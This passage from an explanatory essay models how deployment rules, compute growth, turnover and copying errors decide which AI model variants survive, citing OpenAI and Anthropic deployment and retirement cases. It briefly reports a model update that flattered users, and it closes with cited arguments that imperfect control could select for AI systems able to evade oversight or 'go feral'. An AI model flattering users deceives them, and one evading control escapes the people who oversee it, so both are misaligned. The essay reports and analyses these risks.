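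In the shared-limit model, every ratio b_i/d_i equals C. The variants differ in speed, but b/d determines which ones survive, so they all tie. Theorem A then gives the same final shares as internal time did, and "survival of everybody" is the special case of survival of the fittest in which all variants are equally fit.

A small difference in carrying capacity is enough to leave one survivor. Under a shared limit of 10,000 and a headroom of 10, variants with growth rates of 1, 2 and 3 ended with 9, 24.5 and 66.5 percent of the pool. Lowering the slowest variant's d by 1 percent raises its capacity to 10,101. The pool still fills up to almost the same shares, but the slowest variant then gains on the others, reaching half of the pool about 16 years later and eventually taking all of it.

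McGehee and Armstrong (1977), in *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion*, give two reasons why equal carrying capacities do not lead to lasting coexistence. First, exact equality is unlikely, so exclusion holds for almost all models of this type. Second, even when the capacities are exactly equal, nothing restores the variants' shares after a chance event changes them, so the shares drift back and forth until one variant is effectively extinct.

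Karev and Berezovskaya's counterexample to Hardin was a tie of this kind. Their two species persist in the equations, but McGehee and Armstrong count a community as persistent only if it returns after a disturbance, and the example does not meet that standard. McGehee and Armstrong also prove that two species limited by a single factor can never meet it, whatever the shape of their response to that factor.

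The argument that equal capacities are unlikely is weaker than it looks, because it assumes the capacities are independent. Two fish species would have identical ratios only by coincidence, but a rule that stops every variant at the same total would make their capacities equal. Whether a fixed stock of chips has this effect depends on how a company adds and removes copies.

### How the usual notation hides the tie

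Mallet blames the textbook form of the logistic equation for much of the confusion about growth rates. Because that form has a separate symbol for the carrying capacity, it seems natural to change the growth rate while keeping the capacity fixed. In Volterra's form, changing only the growth rate, b, also changes the capacity.

Variants that "differ only in growth rate" can share either a carrying capacity or a value of d, and the two cases have opposite outcomes. From equal starts under a shared limit of 10,000, the variant growing at 0.1 per month kept 9.5 percent of the pool against one growing at 0.2. If both instead have a d of 0.00002, the faster has a capacity of 10,000 and the slower 5,000. Crowding then lowers both growth rates by the same amount, so the ratio of the slower variant to the faster shrinks as e^(−0.1·t) throughout. After five years the slower variant's share is a quarter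 of one percent, the same as it would have been with unlimited chips.

Mallet simulated a contest like the second one, with growth rates of 0.055 and 0.05 and equal crowding coefficients. The total population levelled off after about 100 generations, but the better variant kept replacing the other at the same rate as before for well over a thousand more.

Mallet came to the problem through two butterfly species in Ecuador, *Heliconius himera* and *Heliconius erato*. They are nearly the same size and feed on the same plants, but they live in different kinds of forest and overlap only in a zone about five kilometres wide. Mallet first guessed that each species had a higher growth rate in its own forest. But in the textbook equations, with equal carrying capacities and equal crowding, growth rates don't affect the outcome, and the two species should have been able to mix. In Volterra's form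 of the equations, a higher growth rate also brings a higher carrying capacity, so the local specialist excludes the other species, which is consistent with Mallet's guess.

The same confusion affected theory. In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson argued that selection favours fast growth in empty surroundings and a high carrying capacity in crowded ones. Mallet agrees that this holds as an approximation, but objects to treating the two as separate traits when one is part of the other. The geneticists James Crow and Motoo Kimura examined the equal-crowding case in 1970, but thought it "probably quite unusual in nature". In *Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form*, an appeal to teachers, Mallet says that researchers have found the point again and again, but that it has not reached the textbooks.

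Either form can describe any set of variants, so algebra alone cannot settle which reading is right. That depends on whether a change that raises the growth rate also raises the capacity, which has to be measured. Mallet cites 128 studies of aquatic species exposed to low doses of poison. If capacity were a fixed amount of resources, the poison would slow growth without changing the final numbers. If the poison lowered b but not d, growth rate and capacity would fall by the same factor, and a plot of one against the other would have a slope of 1. The measured slope was 0.94, and growth rate accounted for about half of the variation in capacity. Three species of rice-feeding leafhopper, reared at different temperatures, gave almost the same slope.

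These experiments compare populations in better and worse conditions, whereas selection acts on inherited differences between variants in the same conditions. The closest evidence comes from microbes. Among strains and species of single-celled pond animals, those that grow faster also tend to reach higher densities, and the same is true among antibiotic-resistant strains of one bacterium. When the biologist Leo Luckinbill bred *E. coli* under crowded conditions, the resulting strains also grew faster than those bred for rapid growth. Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala did find a trade-off in fruit flies, where populations from crowded cultures did slightly better when crowded and slightly worse when not.

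On this evidence, a fast variant with a low capacity is possible but not typical. If AI variants follow the same pattern, the early leader will usually win, and the slower variants will lose the small but permanent shares they would have kept if all variants had the same capacity.

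## What turnover, growing compute and new variants change

In the shared-limit model, a slow variant keeps its share because, once the pool is full, running copies never end, the company buys no more chips, and nobody modifies a variant. None of this is true of a real deployment. Room opens up when copies end or new chips arrive, and selection restarts. Modification instead keeps producing inferior versions for selection to remove.

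### Turnover

Suppose that a tenth of all copies end every month, because customers cancel or projects finish, and that the variants compete for the places left behind. With a loss rate δ, the shared-limit equation becomes

dn_i/dt = a_i·n_i·(1 − N/C) − δ·n_i

A variant now stops growing when its gains only just cover its losses, which happens at

N = C·(1 − δ/a_i)

This total differs between variants. In a pool with 10,000 places and δ = 0.1 per month, variants with growth rates of 1, 2 and 3 per month stop growing when the pool holds 9,000, 9,500 and 9,667 copies, respectively. In Volterra's form, the loss lowers b_i from a_i to a_i − δ and leaves d_i at a_i/C, so the ratios b_i/d_i are no longer equal. The fastest variant has the largest carrying capacity and eventually replaces the others.

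Strobl (2020), in *K for carrying capacity?*, derived the formula while working on adaptive therapy, a cancer treatment that spares drug-sensitive cells so that they hold back the resistant ones. In a logistic model with a shared limit, the slower growth that can come with resistance did surprisingly little to make cells more vulnerable to competition. After reading Mallet's paper, Strobl realised that the model had left out death. A slow cell that never dies can "just wait around for better times". In the simulations in *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition*, slower growth also did little to suppress resistant cells when there was no turnover.

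Strobl also simulated cells on a grid with 10,000 sites. Without death, they filled every site. When the death rate was 30 percent of the division rate, the population levelled off at about 9,150, and halving the division rate lowered it further. The formula above would give 7,000. Strobl notes that the population on the grid follows the fourth root of 1 − δ/a, so the exact level depends on how crowding works. The faster variant still wins if crowding slows all variants equally and slows them more as the pool fills, because it can replace its losses at a total population where a slower one cannot.

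The speed of exclusion takes one more step, which is a new calculation and not a result of Strobl's. Once the fastest variant has settled at its capacity, the brake lets through a fraction δ/a_max of potential growth, where a_max is its growth rate. A slower variant gains copies at the rate a_i·δ/a_max and loses them at the rate δ, so its numbers fall at the rate

δ·(1 − a_i/a_max)

With δ = 0.1, the variant with a growth rate of 1 loses half its copies about every 10 months, and the one with a rate of 2 about every 21 months. If the three start with 1,000 copies in equal parts, their shares develop as follows:

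| Month | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 12 | 4.4% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| 24 | 2.0% | 13.1% | 84.9% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 120 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Without turnover, the shares would have stayed at 9, 24.5 and 66.5 percent from the first few months on.

The growth rates enter this formula only as a ratio, so doubling all of them would fill the pool sooner but would not make the losing variants decline any faster once it was full. Their rate of decline scales with turnover. At 1 percent a month instead of 10, the same two declines would take ten times as long, with halving times of about 9 and 17 years.

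Internal time gives the same answer. Losses remove the same fraction of every variant, so they cancel out of the ratio between any two, and that ratio still depends only on q. But q no longer stops. In this example, it settles into advancing one month for every 30 calendar months. Hardin's savings bank example, with its regular confiscations, works the same way.

For AI, δ depends on what has to end before a place becomes free. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, AI chips generally last several years, and retirements probably have little effect on the total in use. If copies ended only when their chips did, for example after four years, δ would be about 0.02 per month, and one of the two slower variants would halve about every four years and the other about every nine. Running copies end far more often than that, but if a crashed copy restarts as the same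 variant, its place was never open to the others, so the restart doesn't count as turnover for selection.

Turnover also lets new variants enter a full pool. With 10 percent turnover, a variant with a growth rate of 4 that enters a pool filled by a variant with a rate of 3 grows by about 3 percent a month. Starting from one copy, it takes more than 23 years to reach half the pool. Companies release new models every few months, so a pool that worked this way would always hold many variants, some gaining share and most losing it.

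### When losses differ

Variants may also lose copies at different rates. If variant i has loss rate δ_i, its capacity is C·(1 − δ_i/a_i), and the variant with the largest a_i/δ_i wins. That ratio is the number of new copies that one copy would give rise to over its lifetime in an empty pool. A variant that grows at a rate of 1 and loses 2 percent of its copies a month has a ratio of 50. One that grows three times as fast but loses 10 percent a month has a ratio of 30, so the slower-growing variant wins, with a capacity of 9,800 against 9,667.

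Exclusion has one exception, Karev's case of proportional growth and mortality. If each variant's loss rate is the same fraction c of its growth rate, every variant stops growing at C·(1 − c) and all of them persist. With c = 0.1 and a headroom of 10, the three variants end at 9.6, 25.1 and 65.3 percent, as they would with a headroom of 9 and no losses. Copies keep ending, but the shares hold steady because variants that add copies faster also lose them proportionally faster.

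Something close to this could happen if assistants that attract users quickly also lose them quickly. But the variants tie only if the two rates are exactly proportional, and even a small departure from that would slowly bring back a single winner.

### A limit that grows

New chips also make room for copies, even when no existing copy ends. The effect on selection follows from the internal-time formula, though this is again a new calculation. Suppose the shared limit C grows exponentially at rate g and there is no turnover. As long as the fastest variant can multiply faster than g, the pool stays nearly full and the total number of copies N also grows at g. The fastest variant keeps up when a_max·(1 − N/C) equals g, so the vacant fraction settles at g/a_max rather than zero.

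Internal time therefore never stops. The *odds* of a slow variant against the fastest, meaning its number of copies divided by the fastest variant's, fall at the rate

g·(1 − a_slow/a_max)

If the limit triples every year and the slow variant has a third of the fastest one's growth rate, the fastest variant triples its copies in a year and the slow one multiplies its copies by the cube root of 3, or 1.44. The ratio of slow copies to fast ones falls to 48 percent of its starting value after one year and to about a fortieth after five.

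Since the pool is always nearly full, the shares at any date are close to those for a headroom of C/N(0), where C is the limit on that date. The earlier table of headrooms therefore also shows how the shares change as the limit grows. Suppose that the variants with rates 1, 2 and 3 have filled a pool of 10,000 copies from a headroom of 10. If the limit triples every year, it grows tenfold in 2.1 years and a hundredfold in 4.2. The slowest variant's share falls from 9 percent to 2.1 percent and then to 0.5 percent, but its copies increase from about 900 to about 4,700, so counting copies alone would not reveal its falling share.

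This kind of selection lasts only while the limit grows. If the limit increased a hundredfold and then stopped growing, the shares would stay at the values in the 0.5 percent row. If it rose by the same number of places each year, selection would continue but slow down, because each tenfold increase would take ten times as long as the last. The fittest variant would then win too late for anyone to observe, much as in the frequency-dependent model.

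Turnover and growth combine in a simple way. With both, the odds fall at the rate

(g + δ)·(1 − a_slow/a_max)

because what matters is how fast places become available relative to the size of the pool, whether an old copy vacated them or a new chip supplied them. A limit that triples yearly contributes 1.1 per year, and turnover of 10 percent a month contributes 1.2. Together they cut the odds of a variant with a third of the fastest growth rate by almost four fifths each year.

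### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and forecasts similar growth in 2026. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent figures are a little lower. Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The 2.5-fold rate is for additions to capacity, but if it holds, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

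For the number of copies, raw computing power may be the wrong measure. Jason Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with measured performance at running AI agents. Capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference is large enough to change how quickly slow variants fade:

| Growth of the limit per year | Odds left after a year, one third of the fastest rate | One half | Nine tenths |
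|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 54% | 63% | 91% |
| 3-fold | 48% | 58% | 90% |
| 4.6-fold | 36% | 47% | 86% |

A variant that grows at nine tenths of the leader's rate keeps most of its initial odds in every row. With threefold yearly expansion, it still has 58 percent of them after five years.

A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Some of that compute went to research and training, but if all of it had gone to running variants under one shared limit, a variant with a third of the leader's growth rate would have lost about 85 percent of its odds in two years.

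All of this assumes that compute still limits the variants as its supply grows. Evidence from 2026 suggests it does. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year, and Epoch AI attributes this largely to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. In another analysis, Epoch AI says a compute crunch is likely to be near, especially for agents that work with long documents and histories. If supply outran demand, the variants would return to unlimited growth and selection would be even faster.

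Compute growth could also slow. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading companies use most of the world's capacity, fourfold annual growth could continue only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. A slowdown would let the slow variants keep more of their shares, provided turnover was also low.

### Imperfect copying

So far, every new copy has been identical to the one before. Suppose instead that a fraction μ (mu) of the best variant's new copies are an inferior version, which multiplies by a factor of 1 − s in the time that perfect copies of the best variant multiply by 1. Copying keeps producing the inferior version as selection removes it, and population geneticists call the result mutation–selection balance.

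Let r be the number of inferior copies divided by the number of best ones. In one round of copying, the inferior copies multiply by 1 − s and gain μ for each copy of the best variant, while the best variant keeps only 1 − μ of its own. The new ratio is

((1 − s)·r + μ)/(1 − μ)

Setting this equal to r gives r = μ/(s − μ). As a share of the two versions together, the inferior one holds r/(1 + r), which simplifies to

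μ/s

If 1 percent of new copies of the best variant turn out to be an inferior version with a 5 percent disadvantage, that version holds 20 percent of the pool indefinitely. With a 50 percent disadvantage, it would hold 2 percent. If the disadvantage is no larger than the error rate, the best variant is lost, because it turns into the inferior version faster than selection can make up the loss. A flaw that barely affects the deployment metric can therefore become very common, however serious it is in other respects.

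*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) splits the change in average fitness into a part due to selection and a part due to copying, where fitness is the factor by which a variant multiplies. In each generation, selection raises the average by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, and copying errors usually lower it. For the pool with 20 percent inferior copies, the mean is 0.99 and the variance is 0.0004, so selection adds about 0.0004 per generation and copying errors remove the same amount. Without copying errors, selection would raise the average until only the fittest variant was left.

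The mean of 0.99 doesn't depend on s, because a milder flaw reduces each affected copy's multiplication less but spreads to more copies. The pool's average multiplication falls by exactly μ whether the flaw is mild or severe.

The share μ/s also applies in the shared-limit model if the inferior version's growth rate is lower by the fraction s. The size of the pool and its turnover affect only how long it takes to reach the balance. With errors of 1 percent and a disadvantage of 5 percent, a pool that starts with none of the inferior version gets about halfway to the balance in 17 rounds of copying. At 10 percent turnover a month, one round takes ten months, so getting halfway takes about 14 years. In a full pool with no turnover and no new chips, there is no copying, so the shares never approach the balance.

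In AI, μ would come from deliberate modifications, since a company that starts each copy from the same file makes practically no errors. People fine-tune models, give them new instructions, or compress them to run more cheaply, and some of these modifications make the models worse. In such a pool, μ is the fraction of new copies that someone has modified for the worse.

Some changes happen to copies that are already running, for example when a company updates them in place. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) reviews a model of such changes in microbes, in which cells of two types grow at different rates and can switch type at any time, not only when they divide. When switching is rare compared with growth, nearly all the cells belong to the faster-growing type. When switching is very frequent, the mix depends only on the switching rates, and the population grows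 at the average of the two growth rates.

Once the pool reaches the shared limit, and if there is no turnover, variants stop growing but copies keep switching, so even a slow switch eventually determines which variant survives. The lack of growth protects slow variants from faster ones, but it also prevents the best variant from replacing the copies it loses. If 1 percent of the best variant's copies change into the inferior version each month and none change back, half of them are gone in a little under six years, and the rest follow.

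### Survival of the flattest

Copying errors can also change which variant wins. Suppose 5 percent of the best variant's new copies are useless, while a rival with a 3 percent lower score always copies without errors. The best variant then multiplies by 0.95 in each round and the rival by 0.97, so the rival takes over.

Biologists call the general version of this "survival of the flattest". Harris reviews a model in which each copy is a point in a space of d traits. Fitness is highest at one point, the peak, and falls off around it in the shape of a bell curve of width w. Each new copy differs from its parent by a random amount in every trait, with a typical size σ. In the long run, the population around the peak multiplies in each generation by

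λ = f_max·(2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2), with ν = σ²/w²

Here f_max is the fitness at the peak, and ν measures the size of the copying errors relative to the width of the peak. In every generation, selection gathers the copies toward the peak and copying errors scatter them again, until they form a cloud of constant width. The rest of the formula after f_max gives the average fitness of that cloud as a fraction of f_max. When errors are tiny, ν is close to 0, the fraction is close to 1, and selection favors the highest peak. If errors are as large as the peak is wide, most copies have fitness well below f_max.

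The following example compares a high, narrow peak with one that is half as high and ten times as wide, with errors of the same size on both:

| Peak | f_max | ν | λ with 2 traits | λ with 10 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and narrow | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.016 |
| Low and broad | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The lower peak wins in both cases, since the shares depend only on how the two values of λ compare. To win, the narrow peak would have to be about 2.4 times as high as the broad one with two traits, and about 75 times as high with ten, because a copy can then miss the narrow peak on any of ten traits.

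Harris cites experiments with evolving viruses that support the prediction. But for AI systems that design their own successors, Harris rejects the model's central assumption, that a change from one design to another is as likely as the reverse. Because design goes in one direction, there is no reason to expect a steady state. Harris therefore replaces the random changes with a branching tree of programs, in which fitness need not rise without further assumptions.

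Fine-tuning by people is an intermediate case. People fine-tune a model to improve it at something, so the intended effects are not random, but the side effects on other abilities may be nearly random. The errors also have to accumulate from one generation to the next. That can't happen if everyone starts again from the original model, but it can in families like the IBM one that Laufer and colleagues traced through five generations. In such a family, a model that scores slightly lower but tolerates modification could outlast a higher-scoring one that modification easily spoils.

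### Chance

The equations treat the number of copies as continuous, but a variant with three copies can lose all of them by chance in a single month. Such chance losses matter most when selection is weak. *Stochastic multi-scale models of competition within heterogeneous cellular populations* (2016) also shows the drift that McGehee and Armstrong expected between tied variants, with random births and deaths eventually eliminating one of two strains of cells.

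*Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (2016) shows that when variants are tied, each one's chance of taking over the whole pool equals its starting share. A variant with 2 percent of the copies therefore has a 2 percent chance of taking over and otherwise disappears. *Population Genetics with Fluctuating Population Sizes* (2016) finds that small fluctuations in the total around its limit make no essential difference. But when two types have the same net growth and one has both more births and more deaths, *The exit time finite state projection scheme* (2018) finds that the one with more deaths dies out more often, even though both survive in the equations that leave out chance.

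In a large pool, random replacement takes a very long time to either eliminate a tied variant or make it the only one left. With 10,000 copies and 10 percent turnover a month, the standard formula gives an average of about 800 years for a variant that starts with 2 percent of the pool. With 100 copies, the average is about eight years. Very small variants are at risk much sooner. A variant with a single copy has an even chance of disappearing within ten months, and one with ten copies has an even chance of disappearing within about twelve years. Without turnover, no variant is lost by chance, because no copy ever ends.

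*Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold* (2015) describes a pool of K slots, each holding at most one individual. Selection and chance have comparable effects in this pool when the variants' birth and death rates differ by about one part in K, and selection outweighs chance when the differences are larger. In a pool of 10,000 slots, one part in K is 0.01%, so nearly any measurable advantage will determine which of two established variants survives.

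A new variant is in a weaker position, even if it is better than every variant already running. Suppose the variant with a growth rate of 4 arrives as a single copy in the pool held by the variant with a growth rate of 3. It starts new copies at a rate of 0.133 a month and loses them at 0.1, so its chance of ever becoming established is 1 − 0.1/0.133, or one in four. Launching it with 20 copies would raise that chance to more than 99 percent.

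## How deployment decisions turn scores into copies

Launching a variant with 20 copies instead of one is a company's decision, and so is every later change in its allotment. The growth equations start from a growth rate or a carrying capacity, but a deployment metric supplies only a score. Suppose that two variants complete 60 and 55 percent of their tasks, so that their scores are 0.60 and 0.55, and that they start with equal shares. The outcome then depends on the rule that turns scores into copies:

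| Rule | Input | Update | Long-run split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the test winner | Scores from one trial | The higher score gets every copy | 100:0, or 0:100 if the trial misleads |
| Multiply shares by scores | Scores and current shares | New share is proportional to old share × score | 100:0, passing 99:1 after 53 weeks |
| Set shares from scores alone | Scores | Share is proportional to e^(20 × score) | 73:27 |
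| Fill vacant places | Scores, current copies, vacancies | Copies grow at a rate equal to the score while there is room, and none end | 55:45 with a headroom of 10 |
| Expand while it pays | Scores, costs, total copies | Copies grow with profit and shrink with loss | 100:0 or 0:100, depending on costs |

### Releasing only the test winner

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. If it releases only the winner, competitive exclusion happens in one round, even if the margin is narrow.

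The test can pick the wrong variant. With 100 tasks per variant, the worse one, whose true success rate is 55 percent, comes out ahead about 24 percent of the time. With 1,000 tasks per variant, that falls to about 1 percent. Under a gradual rule, the better variant loses a little share after a bad week and can regain it. If the company deploys only the winner, the better variant loses its entire share, unless the company keeps it in storage and tests it again.

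OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. A candidate model goes through automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on testing by experts, and then a small number of users try it in an A/B test. The metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024.

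In April 2025, an OpenAI model update went wrong. The automated evaluations and the A/B test looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and completed the rollout within two days. The new version flattered its users, and three days later the company began restoring the old one. A larger test would not have helped, because the metrics did not measure flattery.

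Releasing one winner also ignores the users who would have preferred the loser. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default can suit every preference among the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

### Multiplying shares by scores

A more cautious company might multiply each variant's current share by its score every week, then rescale the shares to total 100 percent. Only the ratio of the scores matters. With scores of 0.60 and 0.55, the odds in favour of the better variant grow by a factor of 1.09 each week, so an even split becomes 52:48 after one week and 99:1 after 53. If the better variant's score were only 5 percent higher than the other's, reaching 99:1 would take about 94 weeks.

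This rule also works when the pool is full. With 10,000 places, the first update moves about 217 copies from the weaker variant to the stronger one. The shares change as they would under unlimited growth, but the total stays at 10,000.

Models of AI as an evolving population often assume a rule like the one in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), where a lineage's next share is its current share times its growth factor, divided by the average growth factor. Lo and Zhao prove that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals start out rare. With a 5 percent weekly edge, a variant that starts with one copy in 10,000 needs about 189 weeks to reach half of the pool.

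The closest documented practice is in development rather than deployment. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The philosopher Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that scores on two programming benchmarks largely determine which of its agents produce offspring. A firm would be doing much the same thing if it raised or cut each deployed agent's budget every month in proportion to its results.

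### Setting shares from scores alone

The company could instead work out the shares afresh every week, without looking at how many copies each variant already has. The logit rule, which economists commonly use to describe how customers divide among products, makes each share proportional to

e^(β·score)

where β is the sensitivity to differences in score. At β = 20, a gap of 0.05 makes the better variant e^1, or 2.72, times as common as the other, which gives 73:27. The split stays there for as long as the scores do. A sensitivity of 40 gives 88:12 and one of 100 gives 99.3:0.7, but no finite sensitivity removes the weaker variant completely.

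The weaker variant also recovers from accidents. If a software fault cut it to 1 percent of the pool, the next update would return it to 27 percent. It would even come back from zero if the company still had the file. This is coexistence in the ecologists' strong sense, which the shared-limit model does not produce.

ChatGPT's *router*, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is a partial example. *Introducing GPT‑5* describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them for each request, based on its type and complexity, the tools it needs, and what the user explicitly asks for. OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and which answers were correct. Fortune (2025) describes the models behind the router as a mix of weaker, cheaper ones and stronger, more expensive ones. The router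 sorts requests by task, whereas the logit rule divides them at random. Under both, a model's share this week does not depend on its share last week.

Shares can therefore change quickly in either direction. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months. But it also lowered the number of daily active users, apparently because people disliked waiting. In December OpenAI withdrew the router from the free tier because of this metric, which was not among the measurements the router used to choose models. Free users then had to select a reasoning model by hand.

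### Testing and deploying at once

A *bandit algorithm* tests variants while releasing them. It sends most users to the variant with the best results so far and the rest to other variants, in case the early results were misleading.

Whether the weaker variant persists depends on how long this exploration continues. If a company always sends 10 percent of its users to a variant picked at random, the weaker of two variants keeps 5 percent of the traffic. Thompson sampling, a common alternative, draws a plausible success rate for each variant from the evidence so far and sends the user to the variant with the higher draw. The weaker variant has the higher draw less often as evidence accumulates. For scores of 0.60 and 0.55, the standard long-run formula gives the weaker variant roughly 194·ln T of the first T users, or about 2,700 of the first million and 4,000 of the first billion. Its share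 of traffic approaches zero, but it still gets occasional users.

OpenAI's published accounts describe A/B tests and a trained router, not a bandit. A bandit would suit a company that expects scores to change, but only if it keeps sending some users to low-scoring variants. Otherwise, a variant that improved after losing nearly all its users would have too few left for anyone to notice the improvement.

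### Filling vacant places

A company that fills vacancies but never replaces a running copy follows the shared-limit model. With monthly growth rates of 0.60 and 0.55 and a headroom of 10, internal time stops at about four months, with the split at 55:45. If shares were multiplied by scores instead, the same two variants would pass that split in the third week.

Business software comes closest to this. A customer who has built a product on one model has reasons to keep using that model, while new projects start on whichever model is best at the time. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, it made no change to the *API*, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, so products that ran on those models could keep running.

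This protection is often temporary. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that business and university workspaces move to the newest models automatically. Customers who rely on an older model can keep using it only for a limited transition period.

### Expanding while it pays

A company may also let each variant expand for as long as another copy earns more than it costs. Suppose that buyers pay a dollar for a completed task when there are no copies, and that the price falls by one cent for every 100 copies in the pool, because the best-paid work goes first. If a variant completes a fraction s of its tasks and each attempt costs c dollars, its profit per attempt is

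s·(1 − N/10,000) − c

If the variant's copies grow in proportion to this profit, and shrink in proportion to any loss, this is Volterra's equation with b proportional to s − c and d proportional to s/10,000. Growth stops at

K = 10,000·(1 − c/s)

The ratio c/s is the cost per completed task. The variant with the lowest ratio therefore has the largest carrying capacity and is the only one that survives, whether or not it has the highest score.

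Suppose the variant with a score of 0.60 costs 30 cents per attempt and the one with a score of 0.55 costs 22 cents. Their costs per completed task are 50 and 40 cents, and their capacities are 5,000 and 6,000 copies. At a total of 5,500 copies, a completed task sells for 45 cents, so the higher-scoring variant loses 3 cents on every attempt while the other makes almost 3. If both cost 30 cents per attempt, the capacities would be 5,000 and about 4,545, and the higher-scoring variant would win.

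This formula has the same form as the one for turnover, with c/s in place of δ/a. Without running costs, both variants would stop growing at 10,000. Running costs give them different capacities, just as the loss of copies does.

The end of the router for free users is a rough example of a cheaper model taking over. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, was the fastest and cheapest model in its series. The fall in daily users was also a reason to switch, regardless of cost.

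### What growth rate and capacity mean in deployment

A deployed variant's growth rate depends on its score, marketing, and how fast the company rolls out new versions. Its carrying capacity, the total number of copies at which adding another copy of it is no longer profitable, depends on what a completed task is worth and what it costs.

Better performance and lower costs each raise both growth rate and capacity, so the early leader will often win, as among microbes. A very capable but expensive model is an exception. In the pricing example, a variant that completes 90 percent of its tasks at 50 cents per attempt makes 40 cents per attempt when the pool is empty, while one that completes half of its tasks at 20 cents per attempt makes 30 cents. But the expensive variant has a capacity of about 4,400 and the cheaper one about 6,000, so the expensive variant grows faster at first and then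 disappears as the price falls.

Now suppose the limit is instead a stock of chips with room for only 4,000 copies. In the earlier contest, all the chips would be in use while both variants were still profitable, with the higher-scoring one making a profit of 6 cents per attempt and the cheaper one 11. Both variants would keep their shares if the company left the running copies alone, but the cheaper one would end up with all the chips if the company kept moving them to whichever variant earned more per copy. With a fixed stock of chips, therefore, all variants stop growing at the same time only if the company doesn't reassign chips already in use. Companies have a good reason to reassign them while computing power is scarce, as it was in 2026.

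### Retirement

None of these rules includes the fixed cost of offering a variant. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Suppose that keeping a variant available costs as much as running 50 copies. That adds 1 percent to the cost per copy of a variant with 5,000 copies, but doubles it for a variant with 50. Some of the rules predict that variants will keep small shares permanently, but a company would want to eliminate those variants first.

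GPT-4o shows how abruptly a company can retire a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it retired at least eight older models from its consumer apps (Willison, 2025), including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Existing conversations moved to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after paying users who liked its warmth and conversational style complained, then retired it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. Of the 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, 0.1 percent would be half a million people.

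That figure is an imperfect measure of preference, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the model once and given users a different default. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in stages. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use the model in their custom assistants until April 3.

A model can also be retired before gradual selection has had much effect. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day in February, 27 weeks after its launch. In that time, if two variants had started with equal shares, a 5 percent weekly advantage would have raised the better one's share only to 79 percent.

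Companies sometimes keep a variant for reasons other than its score. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the model's distinctive character, its appeal to many users and researchers, and the company's wish to act on preferences the model had expressed in a "retirement interview". Anthropic has also promised to preserve the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

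### Breeders and ecosystems

Unlike a bacterial population, a deployed AI system has managers who can bring back a lost variant because customers miss it. Boudry disagrees with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, partly over how far evolutionary reasoning applies when people control the copying.

The dispute goes back to *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024), a response to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more people direct it with foresight. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility as well as performance, and conclude that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems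 could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish their breeder and ecosystem scenarios in nearly the same way, and they consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. But they find the comparison with domestication too reassuring. Farmers bred cattle and maize for traits that don't help them escape control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which might. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help systems evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistance.

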